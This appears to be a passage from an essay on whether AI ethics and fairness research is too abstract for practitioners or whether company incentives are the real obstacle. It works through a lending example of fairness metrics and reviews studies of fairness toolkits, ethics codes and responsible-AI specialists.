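Suppose the hiring company's lawyers add a line to its launch form for the model's rejection rates for women and men. They copied the line from a consultant who knows the fairness literature. An engineer fills in the form, notices that the rates differ and retrains the model. The engineer has never heard of FAccT and would tell an interviewer so, but without the research the form would not have included that line, and the company would have launched the model unchanged.

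People can use research they don't know. A structural engineer who follows a building code relies on studies of how beams fail, usually without having read them. A reasonable test of use is whether people would have acted differently if the research did not exist. By that test, practitioners can't always report their own use of research.

By this test, AI ethics research doesn't get credit for every practice that resembles it. Privacy is the principle practitioners know best, but European data protection law is older than most AI ethics research, so an engineer who deletes personal data to comply with the GDPR may not be drawing on that research at all. Model cards did begin as a proposal in a research paper, but filling one in uses the research only if it changes the product or gives a buyer important information. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners worry such documentation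 may become an exercise in compliance.

A chain of this kind can be long. In 2020 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own AI. Prégent and Grinbaum used the list's seven requirements to structure a shorter checklist, which includes a question about whether a dataset represents all relevant groups fairly. An engineer can answer that question, and improve the dataset as a result, without knowing about the expert group or any research on unrepresentative data. Historical research would be needed to work out how much of the improvement was due to researchers, and how much to officials, campaigners or common sense.

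The first claim in Premise 1, that most practitioners don't know the research well, is probably true, although the evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly measured awareness and confidence. The second claim, that practitioners don't use the research, is much less certain, particularly since 2022, as more companies have adopted policies and procedures that may contain some of it. An engineer who dismisses AI ethics research because they think it has never affected their work could be using it unknowingly by following those policies.

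A defender of the ivory tower critique could reply that the engineers were right about the papers if lawyers and policy teams had to rewrite the research before anyone could act on it. The papers may suit engineers poorly, but a defender who makes this argument concedes that the research was used.

Practitioners who receive only the conclusions of research miss the reasoning behind them. The form asks about women and men but not about women over fifty. An engineer who knows only the form has no reason to check that group, but might do so if they knew why researchers compare groups. The development lead at the healthcare company told the interviewers that strict regulation made the firm think about ethics less, because the rules had already dealt with it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* nevertheless uses that interview to support its conclusion that regulation raises developers'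 awareness. In the survey by Vakkuri and colleagues, 43% of those who answered a question about documentation thought that meeting the mandatory standards was enough. A company with that view probably won't check women over fifty as a separate group unless the law mentions them.

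## Does the research help with engineering decisions?

Premise 2 of the ivory tower argument is that the research that practitioners do come across doesn't fit the decisions they make. Critics usually complain that it is too abstract. Some AI ethics work is indeed too abstract to rule out any of an engineer's options, as a small lending example shows.

### "Be fair" and four lending policies

Suppose a bank has 500 loan applicants in group A, of whom 300 would repay, and 500 in group B, of whom 150 would. An engineer has a model that predicts perfectly who would repay. If the bank approves only those people, nobody defaults and nobody who would repay is rejected, but the approval rates are 60% for group A and 30% for group B. A manager might object to that difference and ask for equal approval rates, and the engineer would then have to choose a rate. At 45%, the bank still approves 450 people,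 but it rejects 75 in group A who would have repaid and approves 75 in group B who will default.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good applicants rejected | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 30% of each group | 150 | 150 | 150, all in A | 0 |
| Approve 45% of each group | 225 | 225 | 75, all in A | 75, all in B |
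| Approve 60% of each group | 300 | 300 | 0 | 150, all in B |

An engineer whose only instruction is to "be fair" could build any of the four.

Technical research on fairness goes further than that by distinguishing equal approval rates across groups ("demographic parity") from equal approval rates among the people who would repay ("equal opportunity"). Approving everyone who would repay meets the standard of equal opportunity but not demographic parity. Approving 45% of each group meets only demographic parity. Approving 60% of each group meets both, but the bank would have to accept 150 defaults.

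Researchers have also proved that a useful model can't meet some combinations of fairness criteria. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan. In both groups, a model approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal across groups. If a share p of a group would repay, the model approves p × t + (1 − p) × f of that group. The two approval rates therefore differ by (0.6 − 0.3) × (t − f). This is zero only when t equals f, which means the model can't tell people who would repay from those who wouldn't. An engineer who knows this can warn a manager who wants equal approval rates and equal error rates before trying to build such a model.

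The research is most directly useful when the model is imperfect, as real ones are. Say the bank's actual model approves 270 of the 300 good applicants in group A (90%) but only 105 of the 150 in group B (70%). The groups' different repayment rates don't excuse that, because the comparison covers only people who would repay. Most people would call it a defect, whichever row of the table they prefer, and an engineer can start looking for the cause, such as too few past borrowers from group B in the training data. (In practice the bank would have to estimate these figures, since it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

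None of this settles which policy the bank should adopt. That depends partly on facts, such as why fewer people in group B would repay and what a default does to a borrower. It also depends on whether someone in group A who would have repaid has a complaint when the bank rejects them to even up the rates. Philosophers and lawyers have written plenty on such questions, and an engineer who reads their work will understand the disagreement better but is unlikely to find a specific number to use in the code.

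### What product teams asked for

The interviews and survey by Holstein and colleagues are still a good source on what teams wanted and what researchers were offering them. The interviewees, who came from 25 product teams at ten major companies, had many complaints about the research, but abstraction was not the main one.

Researchers had mostly treated the training data as fixed and invented algorithms to correct the model's bias. Most of the interviewees' teams looked to the data first. Only 21% of survey respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem they had found, and the most common remedy, used by 73% of those teams, was to collect more training data. Interviewees had practical questions about how to collect it. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and wanted to find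 them without paying people to score every essay. A developer of image-captioning software wanted to know how many extra examples would be enough, because each wrong guess wasted two weeks.

Missing demographic data was another problem. Most methods for auditing a model's fairness require each person's sex or race, and many teams didn't have this data. Companies with products for American schoolchildren, for example, typically can't collect it because of privacy law and school policies. A few teams tried to use figures for whole schools or regions but soon gave up because they had too little time to work out a method. One interviewee pointed out that a school's figures could mislead if only its gifted pupils used the product. A data scientist in automated hiring described a tool, the "SETHtimator", that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses. It was buggy, and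 the team decided not to use it. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70% said tools for auditing fairness without individuals' demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

The bank would be stuck at the same point, because it can't calculate any of the percentages in the table if it doesn't know who belongs to group B.

Fairness metrics also suited some products much better than others. Many of them measure how a system distributes something scarce, such as loans or jobs, so they are of little use to a team whose product produces insulting or stereotyped output. One team found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. It replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which solved the problem without a metric but made the captions less informative. Another team worked on an image search that returned mostly white men for "CEO". When it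 experimented with a fix, many users objected to the company "manipulating" the results.

A de-biasing algorithm is already concrete, since an engineer can download and run it, but such algorithms solved problems the interviewed teams didn't have or required data they couldn't get. Making this research less abstract would not help them. They wanted researchers to work on different problems, some of which are hard. One interviewee called auditing with only regional data "a fairly intimidating research problem".

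The sample probably favours people who care about fairness. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness, and many interviewees had put a lot of their own effort into the subject. Their complaints are more persuasive because they had tried to use the research, but the study can't show what would help teams that haven't tried.

The charge of abstraction fits ethical principles better. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues collected 54 survey responses and interviewed six people in the UK from start-ups, large technology companies and the public sector. The interviewees complained that there were too many frameworks and that these rarely defined their terms. One said the subject had come to seem "tick-boxy" and "buzzwordy". Another said people wanted to do the right thing, but "we just don't know what that is or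 how to do it". Several preferred enforceable standards.

The survey also compared the resources people had used with those they would find useful. A fifth had a code of conduct, and 24% would find one useful. The widest gap was for ethical design specifications, which 13% had used and 28% would find useful. Morley and colleagues conclude that the AI ethics community is not yet meeting practitioners' needs. The direction of the gap supports this conclusion, but only about 15 of the 54 respondents chose design specifications as something they would find useful. Morley and colleagues also suspect that some respondents did not fully understand the questions and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

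They include a framework of their own, made for start-ups at Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre. It starts with five principles, such as "non-maleficence", which means avoiding harm. Each principle has plainer instructions below it, such as "Use data responsibly", followed by questions for the team to discuss. One is whether the team has examined and documented potential biases in its data and has a plan to reduce them. The bottom level links to practical tools, including code for finding bias in data. This is much more helpful than "be fair". At the bank, someone answering the question about bias might discover that the model approves 90% of good applicants in group A and 70% in group B. But the question would not help much with the choice among the four policies, because a perfect model makes no errors.

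### How engineers use fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are the most direct attempt to make this research usable for engineers. The lending model is close to an ideal case for them because it makes a yes-or-no decision and the groups are clearly defined. Lee and Singh compared six well-known open-source toolkits in 2021 and found gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. They rated IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn among the most useful and best documented.

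In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave these two toolkits to 11 practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each participant first built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records that included the pupils' sex and their parents' jobs. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits and tried one on their model, thinking aloud as they went.

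Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic, and seven of those nine removed or ignored such characteristics. One said, "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it". Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness" and have long warned against it, because other data can stand in for the missing column. None of the seven considered that possibility. The perfect lending model might have relied on income and past debts, without ever using group membership, and it would still approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B. If the bank deleted the column, the gap would remain and the bank could no longer measure it.

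Leaving race out of a lending model does not guarantee that the model is fair, and even specialists can be too relaxed about this. Morley and colleagues, for example, say that leaving out characteristics such as race might prevent discrimination in assessing creditworthiness. Their contrast with medicine, where a model may need those characteristics to be accurate, is still useful.

The toolkits also changed the problems people tried to solve. Seven participants started by predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits worked better with categories. Only two participants objected to choosing a problem to suit the software. Most participants also copied code straight from the toolkits' simple examples. They may have been less careful than usual because the exercise was short and affected no real pupils, but participants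 said they would look for quick solutions at work too.

The switch from numbers to categories supports premise 2, because the tool didn't fit the task, but the deleted column doesn't. In that case, the participants had a wrong idea that the research corrects, and knowing more of the research would have improved their decision. Many people in the accompanying survey also seemed to see a need to learn more, since 32 of the 39 who answered one question said they would explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts.

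Engineers can also use the metrics to excuse a model. In their review, Deng and colleagues describe practitioners in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) who ran every metric a toolkit offered without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to claim that the model was fair. AIF360 alone had more than 71 metrics. The bank's perfect model would show no gap in equal opportunity, but the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, a common measure of "disparate impact", would be 0.5, where 1 means equality. An engineer could report whichever result looked better, and a reader who didn't know the difference couldn't object. Interviewers from Lee and Singh (2021) to Cinca and colleagues (2025) have met practitioners who wanted to use toolkits but did not understand this distinction.

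Practitioners have started using fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners were familiar with them, whereas studies since 2023 describe people using them to audit products and adapting them to their own work. Some practitioners said the toolkits made responsible AI work easier to start because they no longer had to write everything from scratch. One group of researchers found that testing for fairness had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employers supported it.

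Engineers take up software built from the research and put effort into customising it, which suggests that the research is more useful to them than some critics claim. But adoption is weak evidence of better decisions. A company can run a toolkit to satisfy an auditor or a customer, and the practitioners who ran every metric were also users. The review does not give the share of companies that use toolkits, so the rise may be largest among the kind of firms that agree to take part in responsible AI research.

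Studies from 2024 and 2025 show that practice is still uneven. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025) found no common standard in developers' concerns about harm or in their responses to it, and it also found some misconceptions. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Six reported a lack of systematic testing for bias, and eight reported a lack of tools for assessing AI. None of the 15 was a machine-learning engineer, however, so some may not have known what their engineers were doing. A 2025 study of industry fairness specialists by Smith and colleagues, included in the review, found that many had built their own testing procedures and had started to find practical ways around obstacles inside their companies. In some cases, though, the specialists only had time for a superficial check.

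*Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 34 practitioners, offers some evidence against premise 2. Half said that their team had found a problem with privacy, security, fairness or transparency and had not fixed it. Of the 12 who answered a question about the reasons, seven said that a fix would have taken too long and six that it would probably have made the system perform worse. None said the reason was that nobody had any idea how to fix the problem. For these teams, better research on solutions might have changed little, unless it made fixes quicker or reduced their effect on performance.

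The same people still wanted guidance. They gave high ratings to the idea of a reference book that matches problems to solutions, and they wanted software that could explain a trained model's decisions. Well-established software of that kind already existed, and Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that practitioners either didn't know about it or found it unsuitable for their problems. If they didn't know about it, that supports premise 1 rather than premise 2.

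### An experiment with a code of ethics

Few researchers have tested whether reading ethical principles changes what developers decide. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body that also runs FAccT. The code covers computing in general and did not come from AI ethics research, but it resembles the principles that practitioners call too abstract.

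The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Roughly half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, mostly adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, the developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office.

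The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

A news story may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to have agreed. McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples of notorious software might influence developers where a code of ethics does not. That is plausible, but students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news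 may be more careful people.

The main result has several limitations. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 27 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. The comparison group was also told that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message. Of the 105 professionals, 39 already knew that the ACM had a code, which may have made the two groups more alike. Participants were also reporting what they would do at an imaginary company. McNamara and colleagues cite studies of codes in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions while others found no effect.

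The closest later tests are two 2020 experiments by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and their colleagues. The pessimistic essay lowered managers' support for an algorithm, but the effect was small enough that a study of 105 developers could easily have missed it. The technical paper helped only the engineers who understood it. Writing about ethics can therefore influence people's judgements, but none of these experiments shows that a list of general principles improves what developers build.

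### Tools designed with practitioners

The best evidence against premise 2 comes from work that began with a particular task. Model cards are the most successful example. Deng and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that practitioners increasingly use model cards and similar documents for datasets. A card for the bank's imperfect model would list its approval rates for good applicants, 90% in one group and 70% in the other. A second bank considering buying the model could then ask for a better one or test it on its own customers. The card would show the 20-point gap to the person who has to decide whether it is acceptable.

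Fairness checklists have been adopted more slowly. Practitioners had helped researchers design one by 2020. They thought checklists could replace the improvised efforts of a few enthusiasts, provided the lists fitted a team's existing way of working. Early studies found that few people used such lists day to day. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a checklist to their own products. They point out that a resource general enough for every product may not be specific enough to use on any of them. Data scientists and product managers in the study rewrote items and built them into their existing processes and tools.

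That is encouraging, but somebody has to do the rewriting. An item such as "check performance for relevant groups" becomes useful at the bank only after someone decides which groups are relevant, what to measure and how large a difference should stop a launch. These are most of the difficult decisions, and the checklist at least helps people remember to make them.

Some researchers have put the advice inside the software that developers already use. Wang and colleagues worked with ten industry practitioners to design Farsight, a tool released in 2024 for people building prototypes with large language models. It helps them identify possible harms while they are still experimenting and can easily change direction. Another group designed an AI impact assessment form with developers and compliance specialists. Deng and colleagues report that people praised it for matching the EU AI Act's requirements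 and being practical to use within existing development processes.

The review counts only 19 of 161 papers as proposing something new for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and its list of them includes one paper twice. The true share of such work is probably higher, because the reviewers left out papers that presented a tool without studying practitioners. It's also unclear how well the tools work once the researchers have left. People who helped to design a tool may rate it generously, and a tool that helps someone list more harms won't necessarily lead to a better product.

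A tool designed with practitioners can still seem too abstract to others. Hladikova and colleagues made an online guide, organised by stage of development, with a section for self-driving cars. They started with an existing catalogue of 106 methods and tools and removed those that were no longer available. The few people at autonomous-driving companies who responded to their survey found the guide relatable, but some commented that its language was still high-level and asked for precise instructions and more examples.

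### Whether principles should settle designs

Deng and colleagues report that more than 100 of the 161 papers they reviewed describe responsible AI interventions as too abstract to apply to real development. As with the review's other counts, this doesn't mean most practitioners think so. But the complaint appears in early studies and in those from 2025, and comes from people in many different jobs.

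Many of the documents practitioners complained about came from companies, not universities. One survey of more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations were struggling to apply guidelines that large technology companies had published. In several other studies, practitioners could not turn their own employer's policies into daily engineering work. The vagueness seems to come from writing rules for many products at once, and having the writers work closer to the engineers doesn't fix that.

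Other complaints in the review concern gaps in what the toolkits cover. They mostly measure a model's outputs, which doesn't help a team that is still deciding what to predict or how to label its data. Most were also made for systems that sort people into categories. The lending model's two possible outputs are easy to count, but a chatbot can produce an endless variety of sentences. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled even to define a fair sentence or to work out which groups an answer might affect. As more companies build on generative AI, the parts of fairness research that fit engineering best may apply to a smaller share of the work.

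Defenders of general principles reply that critics misunderstand what principles are for. Morley and colleagues describe ethics frameworks as guardrails that should keep practitioners from crossing social red lines but don't specify what to do in each case. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly says that the principles in the ACM code should guide decisions in complex situations, and are not "a rigid set of rules to follow unthinkingly". No one writing a code could foresee every product, and people in a democracy may reasonably disagree about which values a system should serve.

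The lending example partly supports this. A principle of fairness rules out, for example, refusing everyone in group B, or rejecting good applicants from that group because the model assesses them poorly. But an academic who said that every bank must approve 45% of each group would be overstepping, because the right choice may differ between a public lender set up to help group B and a small credit union that would go bankrupt after 75 defaults. If an engineer complains that a principle doesn't give them an approval rate, the principle isn't necessarily at fault.

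But if the ACM code is a guardrail, it should still change some decisions. The developers who read it faced the kind of uncertain situation it was meant for, and the experiment detected no effect on their choices. The code could have made them think more carefully before reaching the same answers, which the experiment didn't measure, but that would be a modest achievement for a document intended as a basis for ethical decisions.

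The reply also leaves the engineer with a practical problem, because software can't remain undecided. Somebody has to set the score below which the model rejects an applicant, and if nobody discusses it, the default setting becomes the policy. Morley and colleagues recommend open discussion until everyone can accept the decision. That could work for a team choosing how to word a warning. It is less likely to work for the bank, where the people with most at stake are applicants who aren't in the room, and where the 75 people in group A who would lose their loans have little reason to agree with the 75 in group B who would get them. (Whether those 75 in group B would be glad of the loans a year later is another question.)

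Morley and colleagues make a more useful suggestion for the meantime, which is to publish detailed case studies of good design. One of their interviewees wanted case studies to compare their own work against. If a bank published its version of the table, the row it chose, its reasons and the results after two years, other lenders could use that more than another statement of principles. They could reuse the method even if they disagreed with the bank's choice. The case study would also show that the engineer supplied the figures and that somebody more senior should have made the choice.

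## When companies are the obstacle

The main alternative to the ivory tower explanation is that practitioners often know what they should do but lack the time, authority or incentive to do it. Someone can accept this without defending the research. Engineers with a usable fix for the hiring model but no time to build it would be in the same position even if the paper's author had worked at Google for ten years.

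Much of the evidence comes from RAI specialists, because their job is to get other people to change products.

### Persuading product teams one by one

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to them. Kate (the names are pseudonyms), who had held such jobs at several companies, said everyone was happy to help. But teams resisted when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Another interviewee, Sam, described a typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch".

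The specialists couldn't order anyone to change a product, so they relied on persuasion. Before presenting results to a team, Dave would find out who had the most influence on it. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", which she thought were loaded, and instead offered to help make a better product. When a team was indifferent, some specialists gave up and worked with one that cared, so whether a product got a proper check depended partly on who was building it.

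Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, looked for proof that restraining the product would cost less than leaving it alone, but never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, and he couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations are especially hard on people who rely on persuasion, because they have to start again with people they don't know.

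Objecting loudly could damage a career. Dave had started the ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups, so they also took on more of the risk. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintains that she resigned, as Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) note in *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’*.

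Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who weren't interviewed may include those who saw the worst cases, or many who had nothing to complain about.

The study includes little evidence from people outside the fairness teams, but their accounts don't sound like a deliberate refusal to take advice. Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replies are weak evidence, but perhaps some teams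 ignore the specialists' advice because they don't know the specialists exist.

### Which practices changed products

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who did applied ethics work at eight technology companies. Eighteen worked at firms with at least 80,000 employees. The researchers asked separately whether a practice had become routine and whether it had changed any products, and the answers to the two questions were quite different.

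| Practice or argument | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness measures built into the company's testing platform | Engineers saw the results automatically | Teams didn't have to act on them |
| Ethics review before release | Teams had to make the most essential changes before launch | Slower fixes got lower priority |
| "The law requires it" | Some companies set up whole teams, for example on fairness in showing advertisements | Other work, such as explaining decisions to users, lost staff |
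| "It makes the product better" | Support for work on false or toxic output | Problems affecting few users counted for little |
| A public crisis | Specialists could push through changes to a model | Their extra power was temporary |

Specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a gap between groups rarely gets in a product team's way, but closing it may take time or mean losing a popular feature. One interviewee said of a fairness measure in the testing platform that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Even a company with clear guidelines and release procedures gave an applied scientist three months to work on a major product before launch, with the message that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

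Outside auditors have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. (That is a low bar, since one ignored recommendation in a career would be enough.)

Legal arguments worked best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". A product manager said that without a legal risk, there was virtually no way to get fairness work done if it noticeably hurt the product. The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Ethics work at these companies is similarly basic, covering mainly what the law, product quality or a crisis requires.

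Many of the specialists did not want the final say. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide because they also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. This is reasonable, since a specialist with a veto could block a useful product over a speculative harm. But it only works if product managers also weigh the harm, which is hard to do when their bonus depends on launching in three months.

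### "Ethical awareness without ethical agency"

Ordinary engineers describe a similar lack of power. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They called the common pattern "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and found it in every participant. They identify five mechanisms that stop awareness from affecting the product:

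- **Responsibility fragmentation:** engineers who work on the deeper layers of a system are far from the people it affects.
- **Compliance displacement:** companies leave ethics to tools and checkboxes.
- **Incentive misalignment:** leaders reward speed more than rigour.
- **Financial displacement:** commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time.
- **Institutional skill mismatch:** companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements without the training to do so.

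Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training won't fix the problem, even though the last item on their list is partly a lack of training. A more defensible claim is that training alone would not be enough, because a well-trained engineer at the hiring company would still have a launch date to meet.

One participant said that the ethical concerns were all valid but that "none of them get raised". If so, managers aren't rejecting the concerns, and nobody knows how managers would have responded. Vlasceanu told the University of Manchester that raising concerns "costs you professionally", which would explain why people don't raise them. Some engineers may also overestimate the risk to their careers because they have never seen anyone raise a concern.

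The researchers included university teams, which usually have no product to sell. If engineers on those teams also know what is right but can't do it, profit is not the whole explanation, although universities have their own deadlines and funders. The pattern may also be too broad to explain much, because almost any employee can recall something they knew was right but couldn't do. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could at least show which of the five mechanisms are common.

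According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), the main problem is how organisations produce and coordinate knowledge, rather than the research or greed. It cites Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that building software in separate modules encourages engineers to treat ethics as the job of another team, a supplier or a customer. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* also lists modularity as one of four common barriers, along with organisational culture, a lack of power to act and a belief that the technology is neutral.

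At the hiring company, one team might choose the training data, another build the model and a third set the score below which it rejects applicants. Each team could work carefully and never see that the finished system turns away more women. A better paper wouldn't help unless somebody examined the whole system. Whether anyone does depends partly on incentives, because the company could pay someone to do it.

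### Low priority, especially in startups

More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Specialists often have to work within deadlines and budgets that product teams set, and companies assign their engineers to building models first. Many studies link understaffing to burnout, and in some, practitioners said colleagues had chosen other work because it had more resources.

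The review also has more than 120 papers on missing expertise and more than 100 on interventions that are too abstract. Since it covers only 161 papers, at least 61 must contain complaints about both priorities and abstraction. Many researchers therefore heard about both problems in the same study, and the totals don't show whether incentives or abstraction mattered more.

Startups have more trouble than large technology companies finding support for this work. Deng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, in which people at startups and small businesses saw the value of checking for bias and explaining their models, but were too busy keeping their companies in business. Calling this a problem of incentives is slightly unfair, because a founder with three months of money left may sincerely want to test the product but be unable to pay for it. That founder would gain the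 most from a tool that did the job in an afternoon, so the quality of the research matters even here.

### When the law or customers demand it

If poor research is the main cause of the gap, practitioners should use tools that fit their work well even where nobody rewards them for it. If incentives are the main cause, a legal duty or a paying customer should lead them to use even imperfect tools more.

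The evidence on customers supports the second prediction. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining models' decisions won support inside companies once customers visibly wanted more transparency. In another 2025 study, German practitioners said that regulators, clients and their own companies' risk management formally required such explanations. Companies used explanation tools even though studies from 2023 to 2025 repeatedly found that some practitioners misread or overtrusted their output.

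Funders can also prompt organisations to work on ethics. Ryan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an interviewee's organisation worked on human rights because the Austrian government required it as a condition of funding. Most of the 17 articles they reviewed implied that organisations adopt AI ethics because it is profitable or because regulation requires it.

Law seems to affect companies even before it applies. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies and create RAI jobs. A delay to parts of the EU AI Act now makes it possible to test this. The Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July a new regulation moved the date to December 2027, according to Ethisphere, a compliance company. If fear of the law drives the work,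 companies preparing for August should have slowed down. Comparing their work before and after July would probably teach us more than another round of interviews.

The evidence from regulated industries is less encouraging. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal that they took it seriously. But they rarely provided proper support or staff with the right expertise, and the testing stayed improvised. Later findings from healthcare and finance are a little better, with more practitioners officially responsible for making models explainable.

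Supporters of the incentive explanation can say that these laws rewarded the wrong thing. Deng et al. and Ahlawat et al. both cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to discrimination law by setting up procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of compliance even if little else had changed. A company in that position has a much stronger incentive to have a procedure than to treat people fairly. But poor research could produce the same result. A bank that must test its lending model and has no data on its applicants' race may write a vague procedure because it doesn't know how to do the test.

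Responsible AI specialists mostly want more regulation. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that it would make leaders take ethics seriously, particularly if it came with fines. Some worried about rules that treat every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect demographic data about their users.

### When nobody demands it

Tools that researchers designed with practitioners ought to be a good test of the first prediction, but there is little evidence on whether companies keep using them when they have no other reason to. Praise for these tools is also hard to interpret. People liked the AI impact assessment form partly because it matched the EU AI Act, so their approval may reflect the law as well as the form's design.

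The fairness measures in the testing platform come closer. They fitted engineers' existing work so well that using them took no effort, but the person who described them said that getting people to act was a separate problem. This is what the incentive explanation predicts, although it is one remark about one company.

The same interviews are also good evidence against relying on incentives alone. At least seven of the 26 interviewees said much of the academic literature didn't apply to their work. Ethics was in their job descriptions, so lack of interest can't be the reason. Six had trouble because demographic data was missing, though much of the fairness research assumes it is available. At one social media company, specialists with the motivation and at least some of the time to apply the research gave up on comparing groups. They devised a simple measure of how unequal the experience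 was across individual users, and hoped that reducing this inequality would also reduce the differences between groups.

### Why interviews can't separate the two causes

Suppose fixing the hiring model takes four weeks and the manager will allow one. The model would get fixed if a better method cut the work to three days, or if a law frightened the manager into allowing six weeks. An engineer who tells an interviewer "we didn't have time" is right, but that could mean the fix takes too long or the company won't wait long enough. It is more useful to ask which would be easier to change than which is the real cause, since the shortage of time depends on both.

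The causes also reinforce each other. Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that it was hard to get support from leaders when neither the law nor the research was clear about what to do. Engineers who tried fairness toolkits wanted to know what score they had to reach. "Is it 80%? 85%?" they asked one specialist, and often there was no clear answer. A manager who doesn't want to delay the launch can then truthfully object that the specialists haven't said clearly what they require.

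Interviewees also see only part of the process. The specialists interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* could talk at length about finding and measuring problems, but many admitted they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. When they say a team turned down a fix because of a deadline, they may be repeating the reason the team gave, or guessing.

A large company could get better evidence by randomly assigning its product teams to four groups. One group would get an improved tool, another would keep the old tool but have managers personally sign off on the results, a third would get both changes, and a fourth neither. The company would then compare what the teams ship. An improvement from the new tool alone would support the critics of the research, while an improvement from sign-off alone would support the critics of the companies. Technology companies constantly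 run randomised comparisons on their users, so the method would be familiar.

### Is the explanation too convenient?

Blaming management lets practitioners excuse themselves, and blaming industry lets academics avoid writing more useful papers. This is a serious objection to the evidence that companies are the obstacle, because the people collecting it are mostly academics and their sources are practitioners.

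Ryan and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners and found that they tended to leave it to lawmakers and organisations to decide what was ethical. The interviewees couldn't describe their own organisations' ethics codes but were adamant that their organisations behaved ethically. Only a third worked in the private sector. The others were public employees and academics, so commercial pressure isn't the only reason people pass on responsibility.

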